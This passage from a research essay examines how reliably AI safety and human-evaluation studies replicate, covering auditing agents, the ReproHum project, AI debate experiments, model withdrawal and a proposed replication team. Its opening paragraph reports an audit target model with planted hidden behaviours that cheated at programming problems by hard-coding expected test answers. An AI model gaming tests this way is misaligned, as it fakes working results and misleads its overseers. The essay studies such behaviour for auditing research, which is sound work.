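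Some tools produced good clues but did not help the agent. One model cheated at programming problems by hard-coding the expected test answers. An interpretability tool picked up features related to the format of programming competitions, but the agent asked generic coding questions and missed the cheating. In other cases the agent hardly used a tool, or followed a false lead from it. The number of relevant clues a tool produces is therefore another measure with doubtful construct validity.

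The 16 repeats remove most of the luck from each audit, but any general claim about hidden behaviours still depends on a sample of 14, all planted in the same base model for the main results. The scoring also doesn't penalise nine wrong guesses out of ten, which would waste a lot of time in a real investigation. Claude Haiku 4.5 is well behind today's best models, which may make better use of the same tools.

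The results also cannot show which tools would help human auditors. A two-sided test needs about 70 audits with a tool and 70 without it to have 80% power to detect a rise in success from 35% to 58%. Fourteen teams could supply these if each audited ten different models, half of them with the tool, though similarities between audits by the same team or of the same model would increase the number needed. Researchers could run fewer human audits by having agents screen the tools first and giving human teams only the most promising one, but the agents might discard a tool that people would have used well.

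## What happened when human evaluations were repeated

Researchers have seldom repeated a study in which people judge or use an AI system, although an AI agent can run the same audit 16 times. The largest set of repeats comes from ReproHum, a UK-funded project in which laboratories around the world rerun published human evaluations of language systems, such as programs that summarise or paraphrase text. The laboratories report their results at ReproNLP, shared tasks in which several teams work on a common set of experiments. These repeats are replications because they use new raters, though the project calls them "reproductions".

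In *Missing information, unresponsive authors, experimental flaws* (2023), the ReproHum team reports that it could feasibly repeat the human evaluations in only 13% of the papers it examined. For the other 87%, the barriers to repeating the experiment were too high or the team could not obtain enough information about how the original researchers had run it. These are not failed replications, because nobody could make a reasonable attempt.

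The team then found flaws in all but one of the experiments it had selected, serious enough to raise doubts about whether they were worth repeating. *Common Flaws in Running Human Evaluation Experiments in NLP* (2024) gives examples, including loading the wrong system's outputs, dropping participants without a fixed rule, and reporting numbers that did not match the data. The team therefore decided instead to standardise each experiment first and then have two laboratories repeat the standardised version.

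### The 2025 results

*The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2025) reports eight new replications of six experiments. The organisers offered 21 papers, chosen for suitability and to balance features such as the type of rating. The original researchers had all agreed to take part and supplied detailed information, so these experiments were probably better documented than most. Each replication covered one quality, such as readability, on one dataset.

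One successfully replicated experiment compared four systems for paraphrasing text. Crowdworkers read a text and two paraphrases, and chose the paraphrase closer in meaning to the text. Each system got a score from −100 (never chosen) to 100 (always chosen). Two laboratories repeated the experiment with 120 raters each.

| System | Original | First replication | Second replication |
|---|---|---|---|
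| VAE | 58 | 57 | 57 |
| Separator | −6 | −3 | 1 |
| Latent BoW | −12 | −9 | −13 |
| DiPS | −39 | −46 | −45 |

When an experiment on definitions of scientific terms was repeated, a large difference between the three systems tested disappeared. Two raters checked the systems' definitions for factual errors and could use the internet. In the original study, both raters found an error in 16%, 33% and 67% of the systems' definitions, respectively. In the replication, the figures were 57%, 51% and 54%.

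The two pairs of raters reached different conclusions even though the raters within each pair agreed fairly well, so checking inter-rater reliability would not have revealed the difference. The percentages imply that the original pair gave the same verdict on about 80% of definitions and the new pair on about 76%.

Belz and colleagues gave the task to AI models to find out which pair was closer to the truth. The models' figures of 25%, 35% and 85% resembled the original ones. Belz and colleagues take this as a sign that the original result is more likely to be right, and stress that the new raters may have been unusual. AI models are a reasonable check on factual errors, though they may share blind spots. They would be much less convincing as evidence of what people prefer.

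The other four experiments gave mixed results:

- In a study of summaries translated between languages, seven new raters produced almost exactly the original scores.
- In a study of questions written for children's stories, the order of the systems held but every readability score fell. One system dropped from 4.71 to 3.85 out of 5, so it would have passed a threshold of 4 in the original study and failed in the replication.
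- In a study of rewritten sentences, the system that best preserved meaning in the original study came last in the replication.
- In a comparison of two summarisers, one laboratory agreed with the original about which was better and the other did not.

For 26 experiments repeated since 2023, the project measures how far the original and repeated scores spread around their average. By its own rough cut-offs, repeatability was good for about a third, medium for half and poor for five. Of the 14 experiments known to have used at least seven raters, only one had poor repeatability. Tasks that demanded more thought tended to repeat less well. These patterns are plausible, but the team looked for them afterwards among many features of a small set of experiments.

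Very few of these tasks concern safety. The closest are probably checks for factual errors and a rating of fact-checking explanations, which *ReproHum #0087-01* (2024) repeated. Judging whether a chatbot's advice would help someone grow a pathogen is harder than judging whether a sentence reads well, so safety evaluations could easily have a worse replication record.

### Debate and the less informed judge

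Nobody seems to have run a comparable programme for safety studies, but researchers have returned several times to Irving and Askell's question of whether debate helps a less informed human judge.

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired writers to argue for the right and wrong answers to questions about short stories. The judges, 194 MTurk workers, had 90 seconds with each story. They answered with the story alone, with excerpts the writers had picked, or with both excerpts and arguments. The excerpts raised accuracy from about 67% to 73%, but adding the arguments did not raise it further.

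One possible explanation for the earlier null result was that the two sides never answered each other. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added counter-arguments, gave judges up to five minutes, and kept only the better half of 32 pilot judges. It again found no significant effect, though with 16 judges it could have missed a moderate one.

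The first positive result came from *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023). Judges could not read any of the story and relied on what the debaters wrote and quoted. They could ask questions and continue a debate for as many rounds as they liked. The 19 participants acted as both debaters and judges, and most had experience of competitive debating. The team compared debate with "consultancy", in which a single expert argues for one answer that is wrong half the time. Debate did better than consultancy when people argued, but not when GPT-4 did.

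*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) then found a clear benefit with AI debaters. The researchers used the newer GPT-4-Turbo, generated 16 versions of each argument and kept the one that another model rated most persuasive. Software marked which quotations appeared in the story. The researchers also trained 30 judges and kept 21.

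Two later studies dropped the hidden story. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked people with strong views about COVID-19 to judge factual claims after hearing from GPT-4o. In the other study, the experiment by Carro and colleagues described earlier, Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides.

| Experiment | Judges | Accuracy with debate | Comparison |
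|---|---|---|---|
| One argument per side, 2022 | 194 | about 71% | about 73% with the story and excerpts |
| Counter-arguments added, 2022 | 16 | 72% | 75% with the story and excerpts |
| Human debaters, 2023 | up to 19 | 84% | 74% with consultancy |
| GPT-4 debaters, 2023 | up to 19 | 78% | 80% with consultancy |
| GPT-4-Turbo debaters, 2024 | 21 | 88% | 78% with consultancy, 60% with the question alone |
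| COVID-19 claims, 2025 | 68 | 70% | 60% with consultancy |
| Scientific topics, 2026 | about 170 | 58% | 49% with consultancy |

The evidence for some of these differences is weaker than it looks. The 2023 comparison between human debate and consultancy has a p-value of 0.04, but this calculation treats the 250 sessions as independent. Judges varied in skill, and the two best were right in all 36 human debates they judged. If correlation between sessions with the same judge increased the variance by only 20% (a design effect of 1.2), the p-value would rise to about 0.06. The team also introduced consultancy several months into the study, when the mix of participants had changed, although they report some checks on this.

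In the COVID-19 study, the benefit of debate came mainly from people with mainstream views, who were right 71% of the time after a debate and 56% after a consultancy. Among sceptics, the five-point gap was not significant.

Judges in the 2026 study improved significantly with debate but not with consultancy. However, the debate group started at 41% accuracy, below the 50% expected from guessing, while the consultancy group started at 51%. Some of the debate group's gain may therefore be regression to the mean. The percentages imply 92 judges in one group and 80 in the other, and Fisher's exact test comparing the groups' final accuracies gives a p-value of about 0.3.

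Debate may also be open to manipulation even if it helps on average. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment in which the style of argument shifted 369 people's verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the manipulated side, whether or not that side was right.

### Why the later studies do not overturn the earlier ones

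The table shows two early failures followed by success. Researchers may have learned how to run a debate, but they also changed what they compared it with. In 2022, the control group could look at the story and the best excerpts. From 2023 onwards, the main comparison was with a consultant who lied half the time. Debate could easily be better than an unreliable consultant but no better than a quick look at the evidence, in which case every result in the table could be correct.

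Consultancy is also a weak baseline in some respects. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that some researchers criticise it as a benchmark. In Khan and colleagues' tests, AI judges became less accurate as consultants became more persuasive, so debate's lead can grow partly because accuracy under consultancy falls.

Psychologists distinguish direct replications, which copy the original design as closely as possible, from conceptual replications, which test the same idea with a different design. The later debate studies are all conceptual replications, so their different results could be due to changes in the design as easily as to mistakes or chance in the earlier studies.

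Michael and colleagues suggest three differences that might explain why they found a benefit: their debates had no length limit, their judges could ask questions, and the gap between what debaters and judges knew was wider. They also warn that their accuracy figures are not comparable with the 2022 ones. Khan and colleagues also found a benefit, but their debates lasted exactly three rounds, and judges who could ask questions were no more accurate than judges who read a finished transcript. Unlimited length and questions therefore do not seem to be necessary for a benefit. This makes the knowledge gap a stronger candidate, although the debaters, the judges and their training had also changed.

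An experiment could settle this by randomly assigning judges to see excerpts with or without arguments, and to have either 90 seconds with the story or no access to it. Detecting a rise from 74% to 84% between two groups takes about 260 independent judgments per group. Showing that arguments help ten points more in one setting than in the other takes about 510 in each of four groups, or about 2,000 in total. That is a lot, but Khan and colleagues collected 6,476 judgments, including practice rounds, though these came from only 30 people and so were far from independent.

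A repeated study is much easier to interpret when it changes only one thing. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), the third study repeated the second word for word, except for an added instruction telling the model to be truthful. If the results differ, the instruction is the most likely cause, though the two studies also recruited different people at different times.

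### When the model is no longer available

A psychologist repeating a 2008 experiment in 2015 can recruit people much like the original participants, but repeating the AI half of the 2023 debate study exactly would require the version of GPT-4 that OpenAI offered that year. Developers update and withdraw models, sometimes within months, and can change a service without renaming it.

Researchers know about this problem but seldom write about it. *What Limits Us?* (2026), a study of the limitations that language-technology researchers admit in their papers, quotes one team's warning that its GPT-4 results might be hard to reproduce if the service changed. It puts only 181 papers, about 1%, in the wider category of reproducibility gaps, which also includes missing code and documentation.

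How much a model's withdrawal matters depends on the claim being tested. The claim "GPT-4 debaters do not help judges" is about one model. Once that model is gone, nobody can collect new debates from it, and a different result with its successor does not show that the original was wrong. But a new team can use any capable model to test whether people judge better after hearing both sides, because that claim is about people. The team should use several models, because a result that appears with only one is probably not a general fact about people.

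Some apparent findings about people depend on the model. In the 2023 study, when the consultant argued for the wrong answer, judges still reached the right one 87% of the time if the consultant was GPT-4, but only 60% of the time if the consultant was human. Someone who tested only GPT-4 might have concluded that people are good at detecting dishonest experts. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that true claims had a smaller persuasive advantage over false ones when AI models made the arguments than when people did. The paper suggests that this advantage may shrink further as models become more persuasive.

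A third kind of claim is about a research method, such as "three ratings per answer are enough". New teams can often test such claims by reanalysing old ratings, without using any model.

| Claim about | What a later team can do | What to archive |
|---|---|---|
| One model | Repeat the study while the model is available, and re-grade its old outputs afterwards | Exact version, settings and prompts, every output, and if possible the model itself |
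| People | Show new participants the old transcripts, or repeat the study with newer models | Transcripts, instructions, the interface, and recruitment and exclusion rules |
| A research method | Reanalyse the data, or collect more in the same way | Every individual rating with a code for the rater and the item, and the analysis code |

Fixed materials are much easier to reuse than live conversations. Liu and colleagues released the 68 debates that their participants read, so another team could show them to new people years from now. In an uplift trial, the model responds to each person's questions, so new participants would need access to the model itself. Researchers can still regrade the original participants' work, which would reveal a grading problem but not whether other novices would have done better. To keep such a trial repeatable, the developer would have to preserve the model after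 withdrawing it and let outside researchers use it under supervision, or the researchers would have to use a model whose weights they can download and store.

Evaluations are harder to repeat when nobody has planned for it. In ReproHum, Belz and colleagues could not calculate some measures of agreement because they did not have all of the original individual ratings. One paper had published its results only as a bar chart, so the laboratory repeating it recovered the scores by counting pixels. Other replications depend on help from the original researchers, which is possible only while they can be reached and still have their files. *With a Little Help from the Authors* (2023), which repeated an evaluation of a translation error detector, thanks the original team for its assistance.

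ReproHum's laboratories now record details such as the number of raters and the possible answers in a standard datasheet for each experiment. A datasheet complements the reporting standards described earlier, but neither replaces the data. Like sensitive study plans, transcripts with dangerous or personal details may have to go to a trusted institution instead of a public website.

### Efforts to replicate AI safety papers

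*Principles for Meta-Science and AI Safety Replications* proposes a team dedicated to replicating AI safety research. Its author, who had just applied for funding, says nobody had yet systematically tried to verify empirical AI safety papers. The team would begin with a summer pilot, then hire fellows and eventually permanent staff. It would rebuild each experiment from the paper's description instead of rerunning the published code. If something did not work, the team would contact the original researchers, and it would attach their comments if the two sides still disagreed.

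The plan lists five considerations for choosing papers:

- how much the paper shapes discussion, policy or developers' practices
- how much other important research depends on it
- how likely it seems to fail or not to generalise
- how much time and money a replication would take
- how recent it is

The author is wary of looking for bad papers, because a team told to find failures will find them, and is considering letting the community vote on what to replicate. Choosing papers partly because they look fragile is a sensible use of a small budget, but the resulting failure rate would be weak evidence about the field as a whole, unlike the rates from the 2015 psychology project and SCORE, which drew on broad pools of studies.

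The plan does not mention studies with human participants. The checks it lists, such as whether a result appears in only one family of models, suit experiments run entirely on computers. Other researchers already repeat some of these experiments informally, occasionally on the day a paper comes out. Human studies are harder to repeat informally because they require ethical approval, recruitment and a working interface.

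Repeating a human evaluation need not be expensive. Liu and colleagues paid 400 people $4.50 each plus a possible $0.50 bonus, for a total of at most $2,000 before platform fees. According to the replication plan, even a minimal replication of some papers could cost thousands of dollars in computing alone. Repeating a long laboratory trial like Active Site's would cost far more.

### Is replication too slow?

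The main objection to replicating AI safety research is that by the time a second team has recruited participants and published, the model is obsolete and researchers have moved on. Under the plan, replicators would therefore aim to produce results within a few weeks of a paper's release, without lowering standards, while others are still deciding whether to build on it.

Readers of the plan also objected that the most important findings attract scrutiny anyway, and that AI companies presumably test a safety technique before adopting it. The author doubts that companies do much of this testing and points out that outsiders never see the results of any they do. If replication waits until a finding is widely relied on, a lot of work may already rest on a mistake. Another reader asked for an example from the past five years in which an early replication would have saved effort overall. The author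 offered an older paper by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, on training models against deliberately difficult examples. Its authors later acknowledged that parts of their original write-up were misleading. This example shows that such problems occur, but not how much effort a replication would have saved.

The objection about speed is strongest for claims about one model, since few decisions in 2026 depend on whether GPT-4 was a good debater in 2023. It is much weaker for claims about people and methods. For example, whether arguments help someone who can also look at the evidence has been an open question since 2022, through several generations of models, so a direct replication that took a year would still have been useful.

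For claims about one model, two teams could run the study at the same time. A developer planning an uplift trial with 300 people could have two laboratories test 150 each, using the same protocol and model version but separate staff and graders. The pooled result would keep nearly all the statistical power of a single 300-person trial. If the laboratories got very different results, the developer would find out while it could still run the model and look for the reason.
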